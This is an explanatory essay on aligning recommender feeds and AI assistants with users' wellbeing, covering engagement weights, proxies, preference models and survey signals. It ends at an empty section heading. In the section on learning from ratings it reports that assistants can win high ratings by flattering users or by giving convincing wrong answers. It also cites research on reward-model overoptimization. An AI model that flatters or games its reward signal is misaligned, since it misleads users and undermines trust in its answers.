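# Aligning recommender systems and AI assistants with their users' wellbeing

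## How recommenders and assistants learn from the people they influence

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Recommenders fill the main feeds of social media platforms, the home pages of streaming services and the suggestion boxes of online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is useful for news, because readers cannot search for events they have not heard of. An AI assistant is a conversational system built on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude are assistants, and so are the characters that some companies sell as companions.

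Recommenders and assistants both learn much of their behaviour from records of what people do, such as which posts they click or which of two answers they prefer. They also influence those people. A feed determines a good part of what its users read, and an assistant may advise someone about a job, an illness or a marriage. This influence may change what people want, and the system then learns from their changed behaviour. Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act in accordance with the values or interests of the people it serves or affects, and this feedback makes it harder than it would be if users stayed the same.

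### How a feed ranks posts

When a user opens a feed, the software has a fraction of a second to respond and cannot examine every post on the platform, so it first gathers a set of candidates. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that in March 2023, X, formerly Twitter, gathered roughly 1,500 posts per request. About half came from accounts the user followed and the rest from other accounts. A small, fast model then narrowed the pool.

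Next, a larger model predicts how the user would react to each remaining candidate. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe how this works at LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. The model takes as input up to 1,000 posts the member recently saw, in order, each followed by what the member did on seeing it. It then estimates the probability of several actions on each new candidate, including a "long dwell" (staying on the post beyond a set time) and a "contribution" (a like, a comment or a share).

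The software then combines the predictions into one score. Each predicted probability *p* gets a weight *w*, and the score is the sum of the products:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

A feed's ranking depends heavily on its weights. Suppose a feed predicts only whether a user will like, reply to or hide a post, and gives these predictions weights of 1, 10 and −20. It is ranking two posts for one user, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's insult to the user's political party.

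| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a hide | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Political insult | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Lowering the reply weight from 10 to 5 puts the photo first instead of the insult, with the order flipping at 6.6. The user is the same and the predictions are equally accurate in both columns.

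*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* distinguishes predicting a reaction from deciding what the reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform. More data will improve the predictions but won't settle how many likes a reply should equal.

Platforms often revise that judgement, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* noted after Twitter published its code in 2023. X still describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, of which there were about sixty by August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code from that month, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. Mick, citing a later release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that by December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested"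 had grown from 43.2 to 55.72.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will take an action. In August a predicted report carried a weight of −234, and some users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of one takes about 0.023 off the score, roughly what a one-in-twenty chance of a like adds.

After scoring, the software sorts the posts and applies further rules. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of theirs. The platform then records what the user does while scrolling. LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day with the newest interactions.

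The model learns to predict engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, likes and watch time, and the company also uses engagement to decide which model to keep. LinkedIn's key online measures are time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. Hertel and colleagues report that their new model raised time spent by 2.10% and the volume of these interactions by 3.52% in randomised tests against the old one. LinkedIn now uses the new model for most of the feed's traffic.

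### The loop between the feed and its user

A ranking model learns only from posts that an earlier version of the ranking showed. If a user replies to a post, the model raises its estimate of how likely that user is to reply to similar posts. The user then sees more of them and has more chances to reply.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a pattern that fits such a loop. In September and October 2024, they had 715 American users of X install a browser extension that collected their chronological "Following" feed and their ranked "For You" feed. A language model labelled the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. The researchers compared these labels with the values each person had stated in a survey, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree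 completely and −1 when one reverses the other. People's stated values correlated moderately with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but slightly negatively with the values that the ranking amplified (−0.15).

Replies may explain the difference. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but their replies showed almost no such agreement, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, yet X's published weights had counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If so, people argue with posts they dislike, and the ranking then shows them more posts of that kind. Epstein and colleagues have not tested that mechanism causally, and their labelled engagement records come from 149 people, so the evidence for the correlation between ranking and values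 is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

X's own account supports this. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces an August 2026 post in which Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in the feed. X had responded by giving predicted replies to friends' posts what Bier called a 15-fold boost. But the code seems to apply only a fourfold increase, since it adds 15 to the base weight of 5, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

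This loop can work without changing the user. Someone who has always enjoyed arguments is shown more of them. But months of such a feed might also make a person angrier or more interested in politics. If clicks on political posts rise, the records alone would not show whether the model had detected an old interest or the feed had produced a new one. Anyone who treats clicks as evidence of what users want has to decide how to handle that ambiguity.

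### How an assistant learns from ratings

After its initial training on text, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which doesn't always produce a good answer to a question. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers first. Then they collect comparisons, in which a person reads a question with two candidate answers and marks the better one. People find this easier than writing an ideal answer or scoring answers out of ten, and they do it more consistently.

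No company can pay people to judge every answer that training produces, so developers fit a second neural network, the preference model (also known as a reward model), to the comparisons. It assigns each answer a number *r*, and the usual formula turns the gap between two numbers into a predicted choice:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point gap gives 73%, and a three-point gap gives 95%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the raters' choices. Only the gaps are meaningful, so a score of 2 means that raters would tend to choose that answer over one that scores 1, not that the answer is good.

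The preference model then replaces the raters. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts far from how it answered before this training, because the preference model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. Some methods instead train the assistant directly on the comparisons, and others use another AI model as the rater. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can often replace the rater.

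The raters in this scheme are often contractors who follow the company's written guidelines and judge an answer within minutes, without taking the advice themselves and seeing how it turns out a year later. After deployment, the company can also learn what users like from whether they press a thumbs-up button, which of two answers they choose, whether they ask the assistant to try again and whether they return the next day. It can add these records to the training data or use them to choose between versions of a model. The assistant is then shaped by its users' responses much as a feed is, but its answers can also influence the ratings they receive. Users will rate a wrong answer highly if it convinces them, and may do the same for an answer that flatters them. The problem of flattery became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model.

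### The value alignment problem

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) define value alignment as ensuring that a system's behaviour fits the values of its principal, the party it acts for. They name three principals for a recommender: users, the system's designers and society as a whole.

The people and companies involved have overlapping but different interests. A subscription service needs its customers to stay, while a customer may be better off cancelling. Musicians want a share of listeners' attention. An app can also harm people who never open it, as when driving directions send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood. Even one user's interests can conflict. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues describe a person whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder and who asks for dieting videos. If research shows that such videos harm people with that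 condition, the platform must either ignore the request or supply something likely to hurt the user.

Engineers have to choose an objective for these systems, a quantity that training or tuning will push up. If a feed should not maximise engagement, it still needs another objective, because a rule against false news, for example, does not determine which true stories to put first. The objective will almost always be a proxy, a measurable quantity standing in for one that matters but is hard to measure, such as how well someone spent their evening. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein explains that engagement is the usual choice because it is easy to measure.

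### Why a proxy fails under pressure

An accurate proxy can still be a bad target. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Researchers now apply the term Goodhart's law to any measure that stops being useful once it becomes a goal.

Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose the proxy equals a post's true value plus an error, and that value and error are independent, vary equally and follow a bell curve. A post that scores three points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only one and a half points above average in value. The rest is error, which the ranking also selects for. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, the posts at the top of a long list may be there almost entirely because of error, and choosing from an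 even longer list adds hardly any value. A ranking system picks a few dozen posts out of a thousand or more, many times a day, so it always selects from this extreme end.

The other part comes from people who respond to the measure. Early recommenders often optimised for clicks, which rewarded attention-grabbing headlines regardless of the content behind them. Stray and colleagues recount in a 2021 paper that companies including Yahoo and Facebook turned to the time a reader spent on the page, which is harder to fake. Most large systems later added clickbait classifiers trained on human labels. Each fix can create a new problem, and Stray and colleagues warn that switching from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. X has had a similar problem with replies. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to its documentation,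 the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with that label. Mick could not confirm from the public code that the rule was already in force.

Preference models fail in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large preference model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on its comparisons. They then optimised an assistant's answers to score well on the smaller models. The large model's score for those answers rose, levelled off and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing.

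### What the system should serve instead

Better measurement would narrow some of these gaps, but it wouldn't settle what to measure, on which there are at least five views. One is that behaviour, though noisy, is still the best evidence of what users want. Another is that systems should serve the preferences people hold after reflection and with the relevant information. A third is that systems should aim at how well a person's life goes, even when that differs from what the person asks for. A fourth distrusts any steering and favours protecting users' capacity to reach their own judgements. The fifth is that the problem lies in who chooses the objective, since a company that sets it alone can change it without anyone else's agreement. Proponents of these views disagree about whose preferences count when a system can change them, what experiments on feeds and chatbots have found, and whether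 companies or the law can replace engagement with anything else.

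## The view that behaviour shows what users want

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what a person does. If a viewer picks a crime series over a documentary, an observer concludes that the viewer preferred the crime series. Every recommender that learns from clicks or watch time relies on this inference. Some people also judge systems by revealed preferences, holding that a system serves its users well when it gives them more of what they choose.

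One argument for this standard is that people give something up when they make a choice. Someone who watches a two-hour film gives up two hours, and someone who renews a subscription gives up money, whereas anyone can claim to love documentaries without giving up anything. People answering a survey may describe the person they would like to be, or say what they think the questioner hopes to hear. Surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than logs of behaviour, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. A system that relied on surveys alone would have almost no information about most of its users on most days.

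Another argument is that when a company overrides its users' choices, it has to substitute its own judgement for theirs. If a feed hides celebrity gossip from an adult who reads it every day, its engineers are treating their taste as better than the reader's, though they know little about that reader and may have commercial reasons for their view. The economist John Harsanyi, whom the philosopher Chris Heathwood quotes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), held that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

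### What misalignment could mean

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender responded to an article about aligning such systems by asking what misalignment could mean and how anyone would measure it. People would certainly rather have Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations than titles picked at random, so the engineer considered the systems already aligned in that basic sense. Few Netflix users rate anything, and most ignore the settings for customising the service. Suppose the company recommended what people say they want, and more of them cancelled. The engineer was unsure whether this would show that they truly preferred to be without Netflix.

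Another participant in the discussion proposed, as a minimal test, that users should be better off because the recommender exists. This person doubted that YouTube passed, after trying to turn off its recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended. But the test doesn't answer the engineer's question, since someone must still define "better off" and work out how to detect it.

The engineer also argued that Netflix has a financial reason to maximise subscriptions rather than viewing. If people pay for what they want, the company's interest and theirs should coincide. On this argument, retention (whether users keep paying or coming back over weeks and months) is a better proxy than clicks. Clickbait can attract clicks, but customers renew after they have seen what the service delivers. A defender of revealed preference can therefore agree that clicks are poor evidence and still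 use behaviour to infer what users want.

### Rational addiction

People also return to things they say they regret. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that this behaviour can follow from a consistent plan. In their theory, past use of a good builds a stock of "consumption capital", which fades over time. A good is addictive for a person if using more of it now leads them to use more later. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers the person's wellbeing or earnings but makes the next dose more valuable to them. A rational consumer foresees both effects and considers the good's full price, which is its market price plus the money value of the future harm. Some people will still start, because the pleasure or relief is worth more to them than the full price. Becker and Murphy apply the theory to television and music as well as to heroin.

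Becker and Murphy point to an estimate that cigarette consumption per head in the United States had fallen by 34% eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Smokers who ignored the future would have had no reason to react to the report. In their account, addicts quit abruptly because today's use and tomorrow's reinforce each other so strongly that tapering off makes little sense, so the addict accepts a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain. They compare smokers who say they want to stop but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot. Both, they argue, will act when they find a way to make the gains exceed the losses. On this view, someone who complains about scrolling but opens the app every night is choosing the best available option, and taking the app away would make them worse off.

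The theory implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm users do to others. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) found the earlier statistical support for the theory "very fragile" and devised a new test, using cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet begun to collect. Smoking fell before the taxes took effect. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but people who foresee a lapse of self-control can still lapse.

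### Getting what one wants

The view needs a theory of wellbeing, because explaining why people make a choice doesn't establish that the choice is good for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers commonly sort such theories into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Revealed preference fits most naturally with the simplest desire theory, the actual-desire theory, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they in fact want, with stronger desires counting for more. Economists came to this position gradually. Heathwood recounts that A. C. Pigou in 1920 still located welfare in states of mind and used desires to measure them indirectly, while later economists took the satisfaction of preferences to be welfare itself.

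The theory's main attraction is that it seems hard to benefit someone by giving them things they don't care about, however highly other people rate those things. Its best-known difficulty is that desires can be ill-informed. For example, a thirsty walker who drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted gets what they wanted and falls ill. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the actual-desire theory because people can fulfil their desires and end up worse off, and many philosophers count only the desires a person would have if they were informed.

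In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends the simpler theory. He argues that quenching the thirst is good in itself, but that the illness frustrates many other desires, so the theory already implies that the walker would have done better to stay thirsty. He reasons similarly about desires that advertising creates. A gadget from a late-night infomercial does the buyer no good if they stop wanting it when it arrives, and may harm them if it breaks their budget. If they can afford it and remain glad to have it, Heathwood accepts that they are better off.

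This defence works, but it weakens the link between actual desires and engagement. Watching a video at two in the morning may satisfy a user's wish to see how the story ends but frustrate several stronger wishes about the next day. Because the actual-desire theory counts all of these wishes and watch time reflects only the first, the theory gives no particular reason to want a feed that maximises watch time.

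Adaptive preferences are a harder case. People may shrink their desires to fit what they can get, like the fox in the fable that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after this fable. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation often learn to want little, so a measure based on desire understates their deprivation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme raised the subject.

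Heathwood's answer to the polluted river does not help much here, because a person who has stopped wanting more has few frustrated desires left to count. Learning the facts will not always change such a person's mind either. Similarly, someone whose feed has offered only short clips for years might lose interest in longer films and would then look satisfied in the logs. A defender can reply that the platform should offer longer films and see whether the person watches them, which still uses behaviour to judge what people want. The platform would then have to show people items that its predictions rank low, perhaps for a long time, because an interest that faded over years may be slow to return.

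### A user with two sides

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a platform that wants only to make its users happy and harms them because it trusts their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take the bowl away. In their model the user has an impulsive side and a deliberating side, and scrolls through items one at a time. The outcome depends on four quantities:

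- *v̄*, the average value of an item to the deliberating side while it is still interested;
- *W*, the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes;
- *q*, the "span", or the chance after each item that the deliberating side still wants more;
- *p*, the "moreishness", or the chance that an item triggers the impulsive side, which goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave.

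The deliberating side decides whether to open the app at all. It then enjoys 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, gaining *v̄* − *W* from each. After that it wants to leave, but the impulsive side keeps scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These are worth nothing to the deliberating side, and each costs it *W*. The expected session length *T* and the user's expected utility *S*, as the deliberating side judges it, are therefore:

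*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Suppose *v̄* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, and the platform tries increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness *p* | Items per session *T* | Considered utility *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
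| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions triple in length while the user's benefit falls from 4 to 0. Just past that point the user quits, which often surprises a platform that has seen engagement rise at every step. Becker and Murphy also predict abrupt quitting, so it is not evidence for one theory over the other. The finding that smokers respond to future taxes does not favour either theory, since the deliberating side in this model also looks ahead.

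The platform could not tell from session length alone whether a change had raised or lowered utility. Starting from the first row, raising the span to 0.75 would double sessions to four items and lift utility to 8. Raising moreishness to two-thirds would also double sessions to four items, but utility would fall to 2.

In the model, engagement is a good guide to the user's utility when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much utility the user can then lose if the platform maximises engagement. If moreishness never exceeds 0.05, every item's average value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best content for the user gives sessions of two items, the user loses at most 0.56 out of a utility of about 4. The condition on value matters because engagement can mislead even when users have no impulse to keep watching. For example,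 a long series of instructional videos holds a viewer longer than one short video that would have answered the question. Moreishness is not always harmful. When more enjoyable items are also harder to stop watching, a platform that increases both may help its users up to a point and then hurt them.

The model partly supports using retention as a proxy. When the content has a moreishness of 0.75, a second user with better things to do, for whom *W* is 1.5, would lose by visiting and stays away, while the first still comes and scrolls through five items. A platform that measures only the sessions of users who visit will see an improvement, but one that also counts how many people return will notice the second user's absence. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking at both.

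But the first user returns whether a visit is worth 4 or 1, so the platform could cut that person's benefit by three-quarters without losing them. Retention is evidence that users expect to gain something, but little evidence of how much. This evidence also depends on the deliberating side deciding whether to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a video embedded on another site can bypass that decision, and a notification might do the same.

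### When a person's choices conflict

A defender of revealed preference can object that Kleinberg and colleagues assume in this model what they need to prove. They treat the deliberating side's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive side as an obstacle, but both sides belong to the same person and both influence what that person does.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a way to judge people's welfare by their choices without favouring any of them when they conflict. It counts one option as clearly better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. What the paper calls ancillary conditions, such as the timing of a choice or the order of a list, may affect what people pick, but an outsider judging their welfare should not treat these conditions as part of the options. Suppose that every afternoon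 a woman would choose to be asleep by eleven, but every night at eleven she chooses another hour of videos. She chooses neither option consistently, so under this framework neither is clearly better for her.

Some people would trust the choice she makes in the afternoon, because she is away from temptation then. Others would trust the choice she makes at eleven, because they think people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone cannot settle which to trust. Even setting a screen-time limit, which seems to show which choice she prefers, doesn't settle it, because she sets the limit in advance and the disagreement is about whether to trust choices made in advance.

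They do allow an analyst to set aside choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they looked only to the left, but this does not show that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar argument about addictive drugs, citing evidence from neuroscience that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards. A defender of the view could discount late-night scrolling in the same way, but would need evidence that autoplay or notifications disrupt judgement to a comparable degree, which the evidence on drugs does not provide.

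*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) takes the objection further, arguing that revealed preferences mix a person's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and provide no way to separate them. Any rule for discarding some choices has to come from outside the behaviour itself, because someone must decide what counts as full information or which influences on a choice to disregard. This is a serious problem for anyone who favours behaviour because it seems neutral.

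A defender of this view can reply that the alternatives need outside judgements too. Bernheim argues in a later essay that measuring wellbeing directly and inferring it from choices both face serious conceptual difficulties, and he prefers to define welfare by choice itself. Whether a person understood their options is also a narrower question than how they should live, and evidence can often answer it. A company that followed this more careful version of the view would give more weight to choices that people make with time and information, such as renewing a subscription or deleting an app, than to clicks. It still couldn't tell which choice to follow for the woman who sets a limit every afternoon and overrides it every night, unless it could show that she misunderstands one of the two choices.

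## The view that considered preferences should count

A considered preference is one that a person holds after reflection and with relevant information. Suppose the woman who overrides her screen-time limit every night were asked which of her two wishes she wants to act on. If she chose the wish to sleep, her answer would express a preference that neither of her choices could show. People who think systems should serve considered preferences agree with defenders of revealed preference that the standard should come from the user, but they don't accept everything a user does as evidence of those preferences.

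### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version of this idea in a 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is for a thing or an activity, such as another video, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

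Frankfurt compared two addicts, each of whom wants to take a drug and also wants not to. The unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. When both take the drug, the unwilling addict lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense because the desire he acts on "is not the will that he wants to have", as course notes from Pomona College put it. Two people scrolling at midnight could differ in the same way and leave identical records, so a company would have to ask them or find other evidence to tell them apart.

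Second-order desires are a kind of meta-preference, which some researchers also use to judge whether a system has changed someone's preferences legitimately. It is unclear why they should have this authority. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that if reasons for action come from desires, there is no reason to follow a second-order desire when another desire is stronger. Second-order desires can also be mistaken. A man who grew up hearing that novels are frivolous may wish he didn't enjoy them, and hiding novels from his feed would serve that prejudice. A defender can reply that the man might lose this wish if he were better informed.

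### What a fully informed person would want

Informed-desire theories of wellbeing count what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts, which excludes a thirsty walker's wish to drink from a river they don't know is polluted. They can also include things a person does not yet want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines having no desire for pineapple because he doesn't know he would love the taste. This matters for recommenders because a user's history contains no record of them enjoying things they have never tried.

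In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt favoured desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, given that person's circumstances. A version of someone who had learned Russian might want to spend the evening reading Tolstoy in the original, but that desire is no help to the actual person if they cannot read Russian.

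A common complaint is that no one can know much about what such an informed self would want. That self would need to know what it is like to live with each available option, including careers and friendships the real person never had. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, partly because a person's outlook changes over time, so there would be many informed selves who might disagree. The problem is serious when a company uses this approach, because it could claim that its users would hold almost any preference if they knew more.

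The philosopher David Enoch objected that there is no good reason, on these theories, to prefer informed desires. People put a fresh battery in a watch because the time is a fact that the watch may get wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, nobody would have a reason to improve the watch. Enoch argued that if desires make things good for a person, there is likewise no reason to improve the desires, and that anyone who does so must believe that what is good for the person doesn't depend on those desires.

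Sobel replied in 2009 that information helps people understand what they are choosing. Someone who wants to find their favourite ice cream might clean their palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting. These steps give the taster a more accurate idea of each flavour, and whoever designs the test can use them without knowing or caring which flavour will win. The reply suggests that a company could test its feed by asking viewers for their opinion of a video just after they finish it. By then they know what watching it was like, and the company does not have to decide in advance what the answer should be.

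### Surveys about single posts

Stray and colleagues point out that most recommenders also use signals other than engagement. One is the item survey, a question about a single post or video, such as whether it was worth the user's time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used item surveys.

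A platform can ask these survey questions of only a small fraction of users, about a small fraction of posts, because each question interrupts someone. But the survey gives it a random sample, which can include people who read without liking or commenting, whereas most likes and comments come from a few very active people. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of this extra data could help a platform learn which content is moreish.

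To use the answers in ranking, engineers train a model to predict what each user would say about each post, multiply the prediction by a weight, and add the result to the post's score. In the earlier example, a political insult scored 0.45 and a friend's holiday photo 0.28. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the photo worth their time and a 20% chance for the insult. With a weight of 1, the scores become 0.88 for the photo and 0.65 for the insult. Any weight above 0.425 puts the photo first.

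The predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that a post whose prediction is two standard deviations above average will on average get an answer only 0.4 standard deviations above average. The predictions are therefore a poor guide to any one post, but a small advantage can add up over thousands of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Models also tend to do better on some subjects than others, so a platform that predicts opinions of cat videos well may still need extra surveys on, for example, politics.

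People's answers depend on the wording too. Workshop participants said that most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell a decent video from an excellent one. YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three favourable options in between. People also give self-flattering answers, a problem that defenders of revealed preference warn about.

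Survey designers have long used indirect questions to reduce such biases, asking whether a post would make people angry instead of whether it made the respondent angry. Platforms have found large differences between answers to direct and indirect questions. But an indirect question may not measure what the respondent wants. Facebook has asked whether posts are "good for the world", and someone could answer no about a post they were glad to see. Former employees have said that the company chose this question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the company chose the test partly for its results, which Sobel's ice-cream taster avoids doing.

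### Buttons, settings and written requests

Users can also tell a platform what they want in their feed by blocking an account, muting a word or pressing "see less like this". European regulators have demanded that TikTok give weight to these explicit preferences. On most of the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues describe, only a few per cent of people use any control other than following accounts. One platform raised participation tenfold by making a control easier to find or prompting people to use it.

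Defaults also have a large effect. When a Meta platform showed the number of likes on posts by default, 0.72% of people chose to hide it, according to an internal document from 2021. When Meta hid the number by default, 35% left it hidden. Neither figure shows how many people would prefer hidden counts after thinking about it, since many probably never did.

The few people who use controls still provide useful information. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on presses of the small "X" in the corner of posts and used it in ranking. Survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of what the company called viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Some users report or block posts to suppress them for everyone else, so platforms may limit the influence of any one person's reports.

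Written requests could let people ask for things that no menu offers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that accepts instructions such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". It adds a term to the usual score:

new score = engagement score + *w* × *v*

Here *v* estimates how well an item satisfies the user's request, and *w* sets how much the request counts. A language model could estimate *v* directly, but it would have to reassess every item for each new request, and a large platform has billions of items. Carroll and colleagues instead had a language model produce 220,000 judgements about films and trained a smaller system to imitate them. That system turns each film into a list of numbers in advance. When a request arrives, it turns the request into another list and multiplies it with each film's list, which is fast enough to search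 the whole catalogue.

They tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using written requests and filters, and eight minutes using only genre and decade filters.

| Measure | With written requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
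| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Films the person had already seen | 5% | 15% |
| Films the person marked as interesting | 16% | 14% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the last. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the requests did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest fall. They also set *w* to 0.995 on a scale where 1 would ignore engagement, so the study provides little evidence about how to balance requests with engagement. Film enthusiasts looking for something to watch are also unusually willing to describe their tastes. The platform staff at the 2024 workshop doubted that many people would write full sentences to a feed when so few press a button. The requests people do write may express only a passing wish.

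### Inferring value from return visits

Another approach needs no answers from users. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that a useful visit gives people a reason to come back for a long time, whereas the pull of a merely moreish visit soon fades. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user either visits or stays away. Agarwal and colleagues let the rate of visits rise and fall with what the user got from earlier ones:

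rate of visits = *μ* + the sum, over past sessions, of *α*₁*β*₁*e*^(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂*e*^(−*β*₂*s*)

*μ* is the base rate, and *s* is the time since each session. Each session eventually triggers *α*₁ further visits through impulse and *α*₂ through usefulness. The *β*s set how quickly each effect fades, and impulse is assumed to fade faster.

Suppose a session triggers, on average, half a later visit through impulse and half through usefulness, with decay rates *β*₁ of 2 per day and *β*₂ of 0.1 per day. The impulsive effect then halves about every eight hours and the useful one about every seven days. After one day, impulse adds 0.135 visits per day and usefulness adds 0.045. After three days, impulse adds 0.002 and usefulness adds 0.037. Visits several days later are therefore the best evidence of value. The method relates those visits to what each person saw to estimate which content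 that person finds useful.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions enough data will separate the two effects, and their method recovers both from simulated users. But they built the simulation on the same assumptions, so it cannot show that real people behave this way. They also leave out long-term addiction. If a habit keeps someone coming back for years, the method would attribute those returns to usefulness, even though considered preferences matter most in cases like this.

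Real data on return visits can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that the median time to the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after briefer ones. Someone who comes back sooner may have enjoyed the visit or may be unable to leave the app alone. Saving an item at least suggests that a person expects to want it later, and the study found that saving was among the better predictors of long-term retention, while large amounts of shallow browsing were often misleading.

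### Designing a feed for someone else

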